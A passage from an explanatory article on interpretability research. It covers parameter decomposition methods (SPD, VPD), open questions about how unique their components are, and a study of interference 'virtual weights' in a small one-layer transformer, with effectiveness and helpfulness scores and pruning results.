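It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. Unused circuits always interfere slightly with used ones, and a strong enough adversary can combine these small effects into a large one. Requiring complete resistance to the adversary could therefore rule out a correct decomposition. The developers suggest requiring only as much resistance as researchers need for the removals they plan to make.

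It is not yet known whether the components are unique. SPD's results on its deeper toy networks varied with the random seed, even though the right answer was known. Grouping subcomponents into full components adds another setting, which trades off the number of components against their complexity. VPD's method groups only subcomponents that matter at the same position in a text, so it can miss those that work together from different positions, as queries and keys often do.

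### Interference between weights

Even a correct list of units would not show how they interact. One natural way to measure the connection between two units is to multiply what the earlier one writes by what the later one reads, which gives a *virtual weight*. In the plane, w₁ and w₂ have a dot product of −0.5, so the virtual weight from the first feature to the readout of the second is also −0.5. This connection has no use in the network and exists only because the two directions have to share a plane.

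In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They described the model using units for input tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 transcoder features. There are about 331 million virtual weights between these units, more than 100 times the number of real weights in the model.

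In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions" rather than "E", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. A bad dictionary can't explain this connection, because both of its ends are tokens.

The researchers gave each virtual weight two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, and *helpfulness* measures how much removing it raises the prediction loss. The "utions" weight is large but harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Other paths in the model usually outweigh it. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place.

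For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were among the most helpful and pointed to parts of Chinese characters. But one can't tell from the weights alone whether the largest ones are helpful, because that depends on which inputs occur and what the model's other paths contribute.

Turner, Wu and Batson hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse network that people could read. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but even the larger cut left about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped at least slightly on average. They estimated that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. They suspected that better units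 would give a sparser description, for example by grouping tokens by language or part of speech.

Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, because those components also communicate through a shared residual stream. VPD avoids part of the problem by analyzing one prompt at a time and keeping only the subcomponents that matter for that prompt. The resulting diagrams use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another. They are not enough to calculate the model's output, because they reduce everything that happens in the nonlinear functions between two subcomponents to a single number. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents combine in those functions, but have only preliminary results.
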